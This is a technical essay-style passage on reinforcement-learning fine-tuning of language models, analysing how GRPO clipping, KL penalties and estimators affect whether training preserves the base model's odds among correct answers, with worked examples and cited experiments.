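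A method that aims at the posterior would need to keep the existing proportions among correct answers. Lochab and colleagues cite one attempt, LAD, which Li and Li proposed in 2026. It replaces the usual maximization of expected advantage with a divergence that preserves the previous policy's proportions. If every update did this exactly, training would leave the base model's odds among correct answers unchanged, even without a penalty.

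## Whether clipping holds the policy near the base model

Developers who drop the KL penalty usually keep PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO also uses. The rule measures movement from a recent version of the model rather than the base model, and in practice it restrains rare tokens more than common ones. Clipping could take over part of the prior's role at β = 0 if it still kept the policy near the base model.

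### The clipped objective

Sampling text is slow, so developers often make several gradient updates from one batch of outputs. After the first update, the model differs from the one that produced the batch. PPO tracks the difference token by token with the ratio

ρ = π(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

Here π_old is the policy that sampled the batch and π is the current policy. If Â is the advantage, which GRPO sets to the same value for every token in an output, each token contributes the following term to the objective:

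min(ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearer end of the range, and a common value of ε is 0.2. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, work out the gradient in four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Gradient | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1 + ε | Â·∇ρ | Its probability rises |
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | 0 | No further push |
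| Negative | Above 1 − ε | Â·∇ρ | Its probability falls |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | 0 | No further push |

Clipping removes the gradient only when a token's probability has already moved far enough in the rewarded direction. A token with a positive advantage whose ratio has fallen to 0.7 still gets the full gradient. If a developer makes only one update per batch, every ratio equals 1 at that update and clipping has no effect.

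A token's probability ratio can move far outside the clipping range even though clipping sets its gradient to zero there. One large update can take it there from inside the range, and updates for other tokens can move it further because all tokens share parameters. Clipping doesn't pull the token's probability back, as a KL penalty would.

Even exact optimization of the clipped objective can move probabilities past the clipping limit. Suppose a prompt has a base success rate of 0.1, each output is a single token, and the batch contains every output in proportion to its probability. The objective keeps improving until each wrong output's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its original value. By then, the wrong outputs' total probability has dropped from 0.90 to 0.72, so the correct outputs' total has risen from 0.10 to 0.28, or 2.8 times its original value.

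The objective also does not determine how the correct outputs share that probability. In the five-output example, the objective is at its maximum whenever the probability of each correct output has risen by at least 20 percent and that of each wrong output has fallen by at least 20 percent. The conditional distribution p* meets this condition, and so does a policy that gives outputs 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.12, 0.664 and 0.216. Under that policy, output 2 is 5.5 times as likely as output 1, compared with 2.2 times under the base model.

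### A limit on speed

Even if no ratio ever leaves the range, the policy can drift far from the base model, because each batch's ratios are computed relative to the policy at the start of that batch. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can be multiplied by anything from 0.8 to 1.2 per batch, and training runs often last for hundreds of batches. After 25 batches, a token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2²⁵, or about 95, or fall to 0.8²⁵, or about 1/265, of its original value. A token that started at 0.01 can therefore reach 0.95.

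The limit is even looser for whole outputs, because it applies to each token separately. If a text has 500 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, one batch can raise each probability to 0.72. The text's probability then grows by a factor of e⁹¹, although every token's probability ratio stays within the clipping range.

A single batch can stay within the clipping range and still move the policy further than conditioning the base model on a correct answer would. If every possible token's ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL divergence from the batch policy is at most about 0.02 nats per token, or 10 nats for a 500-token text. For a prompt that the base model answers correctly one time in ten, p* is only 2.3 nats from the base model.

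With a fixed KL penalty, training approaches a particular policy, p_β, and can settle there. Clipping doesn't define a target policy. It can keep the policy close to the base model during a short run, but the distance it permits grows with every batch.

### Rare and common tokens

The upper limit is 1.2 times the token's old probability, so the clipped objective stops pushing up a token that started at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. If a token starts above about 0.83, its limit is above 1 (1.08 for a token at 0.9), so clipping never stops its rise.

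With a binary reward, a Bayesian update multiplies the odds of being correct by e^(1/β), whatever the prior odds were. For comparison, the table shows the largest factor by which a token's odds against all other tokens can grow before clipping removes the gradient pushing them up.

| Probability in the batch policy | Upper limit | Largest increase in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 1.20 times |
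| 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.23 times |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.5 times |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 6 times |
| 0.90 | None | Unlimited |

In Bayesian terms, clipping allows stronger evidence for a token that was already likely. But if two tokens both rise to their limits, their relative odds do not change, because each token's probability grows by a factor of 1.2.

Rare tokens tend to reach the clipping limit first because of sampling. Most groups don't contain a given rare token, and its probability then tends to fall slightly. When it does appear in a group of eight, it makes up an eighth of the group, so the update can raise its probability sharply. Clipping cuts off these occasional large gains but not the frequent small losses.

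*DAPO* raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one in place, a change it calls Clip-Higher. In a passage that appears in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, *DAPO* reports that sampled answers had become nearly identical in some groups, and attributes this to the upper limit holding back unlikely tokens. Raising the upper range from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, would let a token with probability 0.01 rise to 0.013 in one batch, and would increase the possible growth over 25 batches from 95-fold to about 700-fold. The change lets the probabilities of rare solutions grow more, but it doesn't pull them toward the base model's.

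### Random rewards as a test of clipping

Training on random rewards tests whether clipping distorts the update. If a coin flip decides each reward, the reward contains no information about the output, and the posterior equals the base model at every β. Any systematic change in the policy must therefore come from the training algorithm.

Shao and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with accurate ones. Before training, 65 percent of the model's answers contained Python code, which it wrote as part of its reasoning but could not run. Training with random rewards eventually raised that share to 95.6 percent.

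The odds of an answer containing code therefore rose from about 1.9 to about 22. Under Bayes' rule, this change would require evidence that favours code by a factor of nearly 12, but a coin flip favours neither style.

The appendix to *Spurious Rewards* gives a possible cause. When the rewards carry no information, positive and negative advantages cancel on average, so the expected gradient without clipping is zero. With clipping, they cancel only inside the clipping range. Above the range, clipping removes the updates that would raise a token's probability and keeps those that would lower it, and below the range it does the reverse. A token with probability 0.9 can leave the range only at the bottom, so the expected effect of clipping is always to raise its probability, whereas a rare token can leave the range at either end. Clipping can therefore favour common tokens even though the rewards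 don't.

To test this, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in some runs and avoided it in others by making only one update per batch. With clipping, code use and accuracy rose. The runs without it didn't reproduce this over 650 steps, but further runs with different random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. The original abstract from June 2025 did not identify the mechanism, but the revised abstract from February 2026 attributes the gains to clipping bias.

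In a follow-up note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms under random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE, and with REBEL, which approximates the multiplicative update. PPO and GRPO could raise or lower accuracy considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed but made it worse with another.

Another experiment tested a choice between two equally good options, with no language model involved. GRPO favoured whichever option was initially more likely, while REINFORCE did not. REINFORCE's result is consistent with the drift that ordinary gradients cause towards common correct answers, because that drift occurs only when some outputs are better than others. GRPO also differs from REINFORCE in how it normalizes rewards, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate clipping.

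### Does clipping explain the gains?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping causes the improvement. They repeated the random-reward experiment on the same model several times and found that unclipped runs often improved, while clipped runs could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens at any point in these runs. A version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning also improved, so the gains were not limited to one model family.

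They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the calculation treats the optimizer's learning rate as the step size of an idealized multiplicative update and compares average sizes regardless of sign. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, whereas the correction may consistently favour common tokens. If it does, a correction one seventeenth the size of the noise would add up to match the accumulated noise after about 290 independent samples.

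Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. But in their formula, the average damage equals the whole advantage that correct answers would have had under accurate rewards, so random rewards on average favour neither correct nor incorrect answers. The formula can explain why scores fluctuate less for strong models, but not why they rise.

Other work suggests that these surprising results depend on the choice of model and benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that Qwen2.5 had seen common benchmarks during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady gains. *Mirage or Method?* links the results to whether the base model is already strong at the task, as measured by pass@k.

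The cause of the accuracy gains is still unclear, but the Bayesian question is whether the distribution changed, and the two main studies largely agree that it did. In both, clipping made the model more certain without evidence. Chen and colleagues found that it steadily lowered the policy's entropy under random rewards, and Shao and colleagues found that it raised the probabilities of the tokens in the training answers.

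Removing clipping also changes the distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a choice between two options, small unclipped updates with random rewards lower the expected entropy if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82 and raise it otherwise. Entropy rose in their unclipped Qwen runs. Clipping helps stabilize training, even though it doesn't preserve the prior. Without clipping, the Llama-based model's accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients became extremely large and performance collapsed.

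### KL penalties measured from a recent policy

A developer can keep a KL penalty but measure it from a recent policy instead of the original base model. If the developer resets the reference to the current policy each time training reaches its optimum, k rounds are equivalent to one round with penalty β/k. Like clipping, then, a moving penalty limits how fast the policy moves away from the base model but not how far it can eventually go. Unlike clipping, it gives each round a definite target that preserves the odds between equally rewarded outputs.

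*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to training in which many machines generate text with slightly outdated copies of the model. The method measures the penalty from the copy that produced each output, so the target is the tilted distribution with that copy as the prior. Outdated copies slow the accumulation of evidence. If each round uses the policy from two rounds earlier as its prior, instead of the latest one, and reaches its optimum, the reward counts half as many times, and the effective penalty after k rounds is about 2β/k.

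It also matters whether the update treats the whole output or each token as the choice. Zhang shows that separate updates to each token do not generally combine into the posterior over whole outputs. Suppose, for example, that the first token is a or b with equal probability. After b, the answer is always correct. After a, it is correct half the time, depending on the second token. Under the base model, the correct answer that starts with b is twice as likely as the one that starts with a, and the posterior keeps this ratio.

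A token-level update lowers the odds of *a* because half of its continuations fail. The same update corrects the second token and removes those failures, but the first token has already been penalized for them. With many small rounds, the model can recalculate the value of *a* as its continuations improve. The table compares three schedules that count the reward ten times in total.

| Token-level updates | Odds of the correct answer with b to the one with a |
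|---|---|
| Base model and whole-output posterior | 2.0 |
| 1 round at β = 0.1 | 148 |
| 10 rounds at β = 1 | 2.6 |
| 100 rounds at β = 10 | 2.05 |

For token-level updates, moving the reference frequently can therefore bring the result closer to the original base model's posterior, provided each round is small. Zhang notes that measuring each token's value differently, to account for how the penalized optimum would continue the text, recovers the whole-output posterior directly.

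Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, explain why a KL term is useful when another policy produced the data. At the penalized optimum, the quantity

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

has the same value for every output that the reference policy π_ref can produce. An update that measures each output against the group's average of this quantity is therefore zero at the optimum, whichever policy sampled the outputs. Without the KL term, the same kind of update generally needs to weight each output by the product of its token ratios, and these products vary enormously for long texts.

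Clipping alone may not keep training stable when rewards are rare. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to reverse sequences of two symbols, rewarding them only when the whole sequence was correct. The standard GRPO runs combined clipping with a KL penalty of 0.04, measured from the policy that sampled the batch. The table gives the share of sequences with any mistake.

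| Method | Length 7 | Length 8 | Length 9 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the KL penalty | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| GRPO without it | 66.6% | 92.5% | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| PPO with clipping only | 12.0% | 26.3% | 90.6% | Over 95% |
| Target policy optimization | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |

Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training even though clipping was still active. PPO, however, did well on the two shorter lengths with clipping alone. Because the models had no pretrained knowledge to preserve, the experiment tests stability rather than closeness to a useful prior.

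Kaddour's method, the last in the table, applies one multiplicative update to the probabilities of the sampled outputs, using standardized scores, and trains the policy to match the result. The policy that sampled the batch acts as the prior. A prior only one batch old can still make a large difference to training. When Kaddour removed the old probabilities from the target in a separate test, so that only the scores mattered, the error at length 10 rose from 7.4 percent to over 99 percent.

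### When clipping preserves the odds

Clipping can in principle counteract the drift toward common answers because the upper limit is the same multiple for every token. Suppose the five-output example has one token per output, the batch represents every output in proportion to its probability, and training takes many small gradient steps on that batch. Output 2 grows fastest and reaches its limit first, when its odds over output 1 have risen from 2.2 to about 2.4. Its samples then stop contributing to the gradient, while output 1 continues to grow. By the time every output has reached its limit, the odds are close to 2.2 again.

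Under these conditions, clipped gradient steps behave much like one multiplicative update. Ordinary training is far from meeting them, since clipping usually affects fewer than 1 percent of tokens in GRPO runs, according to Chen and colleagues. With so few tokens clipped, clipping does little to counter the gradient's bias toward common outputs. More updates per batch would make clipping act more often, but they would also fit the policy more closely to a small sample and make correct outputs missing from that sample less likely. As normally used, clipping therefore doesn't preserve the base model's odds or keep the policy at a fixed distance from the base model.

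## Whether a language model can represent and reach the conditional distribution

The proof that p_β converges to p* takes p_β to be the best of all possible policies. A language model can represent only some of these policies, and gradient training may not find the best of those. So a model might be unable to represent p* even if its update rule kept the base model's odds exactly.

### An infinite divergence

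A language model computes the probability of each token with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero. Every text therefore has positive probability, including the wrong answers that p* rules out. Each wrong answer y adds an infinite term, q(y)·log(q(y)/0), to KL(q‖p*), so the whole divergence is infinite. It is infinite whether the model is wrong once in a billion attempts or every time, so it can't guide training.

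As Dymetman points out, no choice of β avoids this problem. The usual objective minimizes KL(q‖p_β), which is finite because p_β leaves some probability on wrong outputs. Training with that objective can therefore approach p* only through p_β. For a small β and a model that is usually right, the divergence is roughly

KL(q‖p_β) ≈ (1 − m)/β + m·KL(q_correct‖p*)

where m is the model's success rate and q_correct is the model restricted to correct outputs. The cost of errors grows without limit as β shrinks, but the cost of a distorted split among correct outputs stays the same. Keeping only a family of solutions that made up a tenth of the base model's correct answers, as in the earlier example, costs 2.3 nats. At β = 0.001, an increase of only 0.23 percentage points in the success rate makes up for it.

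### Success rate against closeness to p*

Dymetman compares two candidate policies for the five-output example.

| Candidate | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Outputs 4 and 5 together | Total variation distance from p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate 0.93 | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Success rate 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The candidate with the lower success rate is almost p*, with a few errors mixed in. The other produces output 3 nearly every time. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the more successful candidate's expected reward is 0.05 higher and its penalty is 0.78β larger. That candidate has the higher objective whenever β is below about 0.064, although it is much further from p*.

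At such a small β, p* itself would beat both candidates. The comparison therefore matters only if the model can't represent p* or anything close to it. Dymetman argues that this is the usual situation, which statisticians call misspecification. A model can easily memorize one correct answer by giving a high probability to the right token at each position. To reproduce p*, it needs the next-token probabilities

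p*(token | text so far) = π₀(token | text so far)·V(text with the token)/V(text so far)

where V is the base model's chance of finishing correctly from that point. The network would have to know, at every step, how likely each possible continuation is to succeed. For a hard mathematics problem, this could mean judging an approach before trying it. Dymetman cites proofs by Lin and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues that, for some base models and simple checkers, no standard language model can match p*.

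A limit of this kind can affect whole strategies. Suppose a model solves a problem in two ways, with success rates of 95 and 90 percent, and uses each half the time. Suppose also that training can change how often it uses each strategy but can't remove the errors within either. Under p*, the weaker strategy would produce 49 percent of the answers. The best policy this model can reach under the usual objective weights each strategy's original share by exp(success rate/β), which at β = 0.01 leaves the weaker strategy with 0.7 percent. This policy nearly eliminates a strategy that works 90 percent of the time, and its success rate is about 2.4 percentage points higher than that of a policy with the shares of p*.

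### An experiment with 27 sequences

Dymetman tested the argument on a model small enough to calculate exactly. The outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 possibilities. The checker accepts a sequence if its first token equals its last, so nine are correct. The base model has randomly generated, mildly uneven probabilities and a success rate of about 0.35.

The trained model is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Its third token can't depend on the first, so it can't represent p*. For each value of β, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the penalized objective, with exact gradients and no sampling.

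| β | Entropy in nats | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | (0,0,0) at 37%, with about 19 sequences sharing the probability |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | (0,0,0) at 63%, (1,1,1) at 20%, (2,2,2) at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | (0,0,0) at 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | (0,0,0) at 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | (0,0,0) at 99.6% |

With a strong penalty, the model's entropy was about 3.1, near that of the base model, while the entropy of p* is about 2.0. As the penalty coefficient β fell, the success rate rose to nearly 1, but the total variation distance from p* fell only at first, then rose to about 0.67.

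Other bigram models come much closer. The closest that Dymetman found in total variation is about 0.37 from p*. The best by KL(p*‖q) has a divergence of about 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. However, this KL fit is correct only 39 percent of the time, barely more often than the base model. The total-variation fit must be correct at least 63 percent of the time, because the distance can't be smaller than the error rate. A developer who wants correct answers might reasonably reject both.

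Misspecification explains only part of the collapse. Because the third token depends only on the second, a bigram model that is always correct can produce at most three sequences, one for each middle token. The three sequences with identical tokens are one such set, and the model can mix them in any proportions. At β = 0.2 it came close to such a mixture, giving (0,0,0) about 65 percent of their combined probability. The distances Dymetman reports imply roughly the same share under the base model, so the trained model seems to have kept the base model's odds among these three sequences.

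The further collapse onto (0,0,0) has a different cause. Gradient ascent did not find a better policy that the model could represent. A mixture of the three sequences would also be fully correct, and it would be about 1.7 nats from the base model, compared with about 2.2 nats for (0,0,0) alone, so it would score higher on the penalized objective.

Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models and found the same pattern. At β = 0.02, the average success rate was 0.996 and the average distance from p* was 0.70. In ordinary training, the trained model usually has the same architecture as its base model, but here the bigram model can't represent even the base model exactly, because the base model's third token can depend on both earlier tokens.

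### Collapse in a model that can represent p*

When Dymetman removed the bigram restriction, the model could represent p* exactly, but it still collapsed when training began at the base model with a small β. He attributes the collapse to the steep early gradient toward correctness, which moves the policy close to a single sequence before it can get near p*. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. Dymetman gives no figures for either result.

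The drift of ordinary gradients toward common answers is a likely contributor. This drift slows as errors become rarer, which would also explain why lowering β in stages helps. A solution found at a moderate β can already be correct almost every time, so the odds should move less when training continues from there with a smaller β. A run that starts with a very small β has to make the whole improvement while the penalty barely constrains the odds.

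Dymetman calls his account of collapse under misspecification a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. The experiments are also tiny. A large language model is far more flexible than a bigram model, and the experiments don't estimate how close it could come to p*.

### Training toward p* directly

Reversing the divergence makes it finite. For a model with success rate m,

KL(p*‖q) = −log m + KL(p*‖q_correct)

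This is the forward KL. Raising the success rate from 0.93 to 0.98 lowers it by only 0.05 nats, while splitting probability unevenly among correct outputs can raise it by much more. Of Dymetman's two candidates, the one near p* has a forward KL of 0.07 and the other has 0.91, regardless of β.

The simplest way to minimize the forward KL is to train the model to imitate the base model's correct outputs. The model may overfit because the set of samples is fixed, and the base model produces few correct outputs for hard prompts. Another method samples from the current model and weights each correct output by p*(y)/q(y). Outputs get more weight the rarer they are relative to their probability under p*. The base model's odds therefore continue to influence training, unlike in a policy gradient with only a binary reward.

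Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences that runs between the two KL directions, controlled by a number α between 0 and 1. In training, each output receives the score

(p*(y)/q(y))^(1−α) − 1

At α = 0, the method minimizes the forward KL. When α is close to 1, every correct output scores about 0 and every wrong one scores −1, which is equivalent to an ordinary binary reward. An α near 1 therefore has much the same effect as a β near 0, because in both cases the success rate outweighs everything else. The ranking of Dymetman's two candidates changes at an α of about 0.92.

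Calculating p* requires the base success rate A for each prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from four sampled answers and found no clear advantage in using 128. They also capped the scores, because training was unstable at low α without a cap.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check, and tested it on 200 unseen problems. The table gives pass@1, pass@256 and, as a measure of variety, the entropy of the earlier theorems the proofs relied on.

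| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of theorems used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Unpenalized GRPO raised the model's pass@1, but the trained model solved 11 fewer problems in 256 attempts than the base model did. For one problem, all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical. At α = 0.25, the model kept most of its variety and solved four more problems than the base model, but its pass@1 rose less than half as much as with unpenalized GRPO. It solved only three more problems than the model trained using GRPO with a penalty. The run at α = 0.999 closely resembled unpenalized GRPO, as the theory predicts.

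None of these models was close to p*, which would answer correctly at the first attempt whenever the base model had any chance of success. The test problems were new, so part of the shortfall may reflect poor generalization. The model trained with GRPO at β = 0.1 probably also stopped well short of its theoretical optimum, which is correct more than 99 percent of the time on any problem that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts. The penalty may therefore have preserved variety mainly by slowing training.

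Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that filtering the base model is a sound goal and that the choice of divergence causes the loss of diversity. They leave open whether a low α works because it changes the path of training or because it changes the best policy the network can represent. To find out, they suggest raising α gradually during a run. If the model stayed more varied than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would matter. Raising α gradually resembles lowering β in stages, which helped in Dymetman's unrestricted model.

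### Rehearsing the base model's correct answers

A related method uses the forward direction only on problems the model has already mastered. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first has the starting model try each training problem eight times. If enough attempts succeed (at least six for one model, seven for another), the method takes one more sample and keeps it if it is correct. Training then uses ordinary reinforcement learning on the harder problems, with no penalty there for moving away from the starting model, and adds a penalty for making the saved answers less likely.

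The saved answers are samples from p*, since the researchers drew them from the starting model and kept only the correct ones. But the starting model usually answers these problems correctly, so p* is close to that model. The method therefore targets p* on the problems where conditioning would change the model least.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries on the BIRD benchmark and tested on both BIRD and Spider. The table gives pass@16 and the accuracy of a single answer built from the most likely token at each step. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure of how two distributions differ, based on their average.

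| Training | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| GRPO, usual KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL on mastered problems | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon on mastered problems | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

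Li and colleagues blame the usual KL direction for the loss of diversity. But the two directions give almost the same pass@16 on BIRD and differ only on Spider. The comparison also changes which problems are penalized, since the forward penalty covers only mastered problems, while the usual penalty also covers problems the model is still learning.

In another test, they built a model that wrote database queries in five styles. After GRPO with the usual penalty, the model used mostly one style. With the forward penalty, it kept more of them. If the styles were equally successful, the penalized optimum would keep their original proportions, so it can't explain this collapse.

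When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every training problem, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6 percent, above the starting model's 75.0, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4 percent, below GRPO's. As in the Lean experiment, the setting that did most to preserve the starting model's correct answers gave the widest coverage but a smaller gain in accuracy.

For mathematics, they averaged pass@k over seven benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average was 65.4 percent before training, 67.7 percent after GRPO and 70.4 percent with the forward penalty. For the Llama model, it fell from 55.1 percent before training to 51.8 percent after GRPO and 54.4 percent with the forward penalty.

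### Limits of the forward direction

Adding a forward penalty to the reward is not the same as minimizing the forward KL to p*. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a model choosing among strategies still concentrates on the best one if the reward gap is large relative to the penalty. The combined share of all other strategies is at most

β·(1 − s)/Δ

where s is the best strategy's share under the reference model and Δ is the gap to the next best. In the earlier example with success rates of 95 and 90 percent, the weaker strategy keeps about 9 percent at β = 0.01. That is far more than the 0.7 percent under the usual penalty but far less than its 49 percent share under p*. Minimizing the forward KL to p* would give it the full 49 percent.

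More variety isn't always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and found that the usual direction of the KL penalty worked better than the forward direction. The paper suggests that the forward penalty kept the model's entropy higher than the task required.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the usual direction can also protect existing knowledge. A model trained on its own samples can shift one kind of answer toward the target and leave the others alone, whereas imitation has to take probability from old behaviour to cover the whole target. The risk of losing knowledge is greatest when the target answers come from another source, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It should be smaller for p*, because the base model already produces every answer in that target.

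## What training runs with little or no penalty show

Training without a penalty may still produce something like a posterior. The most direct test is to compare a trained model's KL divergence from its base model with the smallest divergence needed to reach its success rate.

### The divergence that success requires

Take one prompt with base success rate A and a trained policy q with success rate μ. Let q_correct and q_wrong be q restricted to correct and to incorrect outputs. The divergence from the base model then splits into three terms:

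KL(q‖π₀) = [μ·log(μ/A) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − A))] + μ·KL(q_correct‖p*) + (1 − μ)·KL(q_wrong‖π₀(· | rejected))

The term in square brackets is the smallest KL divergence that can raise the success rate from A to μ. The other two terms measure how much training changed the proportions among correct outputs and among incorrect ones. Neither can be negative, and both are zero only if q is the tilted distribution with success rate μ. Any divergence beyond the bracketed term therefore comes from changes that were not needed to reach μ.

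Going from 10 to 90 percent success requires 1.76 nats per response. If a model that improved this much is 5 nats from its base model, 3.24 of them are excess. In the five-output example, the excess grows as ordinary gradient steps shift probability toward output 2:

| Success rate | Required | Excess | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
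| Limit | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.51 |

For a real model, a developer would estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the trained model, adding up log q − log π₀ over the tokens of each response, and averaging the totals. Checking samples from both models gives estimates of μ and A. The developer has to do the calculation separately for each prompt, because using average success rates understates the required divergence. If two prompts have base rates of 1 and 19 percent, raising both to 90 percent takes an average of 2.5 nats, but using their average base rate of 10 percent gives only 1.76.

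A positive excess rules out exact conditioning on correctness, but the cause may be harmless. Longer answers, a new format or different wording all increase the excess, and small changes add up over hundreds of tokens. To find out whether the model has lost solutions, we can sort correct answers by method and compare each method's share before and after training. The KL divergence between the two sets of shares is a lower bound on KL(q_correct‖p*).

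Another test needs no KL estimate. The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of any group of outputs by at most μ/A. If the base model solves a prompt half the time and opens 1 percent of its answers with a certain phrase, conditioning can raise that share to at most 2 percent. This limit matters because training changes openings a great deal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared Olmo-3 and Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning and found the largest divergence at the first few tokens. Conditioning may account for some of this change, since the favoured openings can lead to better answers. When the researchers forced such an opening on the Qwen3-14B base model, reinforcement learning added little further accuracy.

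### Reading a KL log

Lambert shows the log of a run that trained the base model OLMo-2-7B with GRPO at β = 0, so nothing in the objective limited the KL divergence from the base model. Over about a million sampled answers, the reward climbed, while the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated without a steady increase. Lambert calls this a healthy shape.

We can't tell from the curve alone whether the model approached a posterior. Along the path of tilted distributions, the divergence rises whenever the success rate does, so it shouldn't fluctuate while the reward climbs. But differences in prompts between batches and sampling noise could be enough to explain the fluctuations. To work out how much of the divergence was needed to reach the success rate and how much was excess, we would also need the success rate for each prompt and the scale of the KL axis.

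Many logs report the divergence per token, which makes its scale easy to misread. For a 500-token response, a total of 1.76 nats is only 0.0035 nats per token, and a logged value of 0.01 nats per token means 5 nats for the whole response.

The logged value is also an estimate. The simplest estimator, called K1, averages log(q/π₀) over sampled tokens. A popular alternative, K3, averages

ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π₀/q

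Both estimators have the right average, and K3 usually varies less, but it can badly understate a collapse. Suppose the base model chooses evenly between two tokens and the trained model picks one of them 99.9 percent of the time. The true divergence is 0.69 nats. A batch of 100 samples has a 90 percent chance of missing the rare token, in which case K3 estimates only 0.19 nats. Nearly all of the difference comes from the rare token, which appears on average once in a thousand samples.

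### When the configured β is not the β in effect

The same estimators can also change what training optimizes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared subtracting the KL estimate from the reward with adding it to the loss, the function that the software differentiates. The software treats the sampled outputs as fixed, so the gradient of a penalty in the loss leaves out how a change in the policy affects which outputs appear.

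| Estimator | Where it goes | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Gradient of the intended penalty | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 | Reward | Biased gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Gradient of the forward KL at each token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty's expected gradient is the average of ∇log q over the model's own distribution, which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. The run therefore behaves as if β were zero, with some added noise, whatever the configured β.

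GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss. For single-token answers, we can calculate the resulting optimum. It keeps the base model's odds between equally rewarded answers but responds much less strongly to the reward than the optimum under the intended penalty. Suppose A = 0.5 and β = 0.04, and leave GRPO's reward normalization aside. Under the intended penalty, the optimal policy makes one mistake in about 70 billion answers. With K3 in the loss, it is wrong 2 percent of the time, the same error rate that the intended penalty would give with β at about 0.26. Lowering β to 0.001 brings the error rate with K3 down to 0.05 percent. In runs of this kind, the reward therefore counts as weaker evidence at the optimum than the configured β implies.

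Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with values of β from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss; at β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 percent higher on science questions outside the training domain. In both stable configurations, a smaller β gave higher accuracy. They also note that none of the four configurations is exact when outdated copies of the model generate the training text.

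### Long runs with and without a penalty

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the divergence in both directions. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *DAPO*, which has no KL penalty, until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint with different penalties. These pulled the model toward the peak checkpoint instead of the original base model, because pulling it toward the base model had quickly worsened performance.

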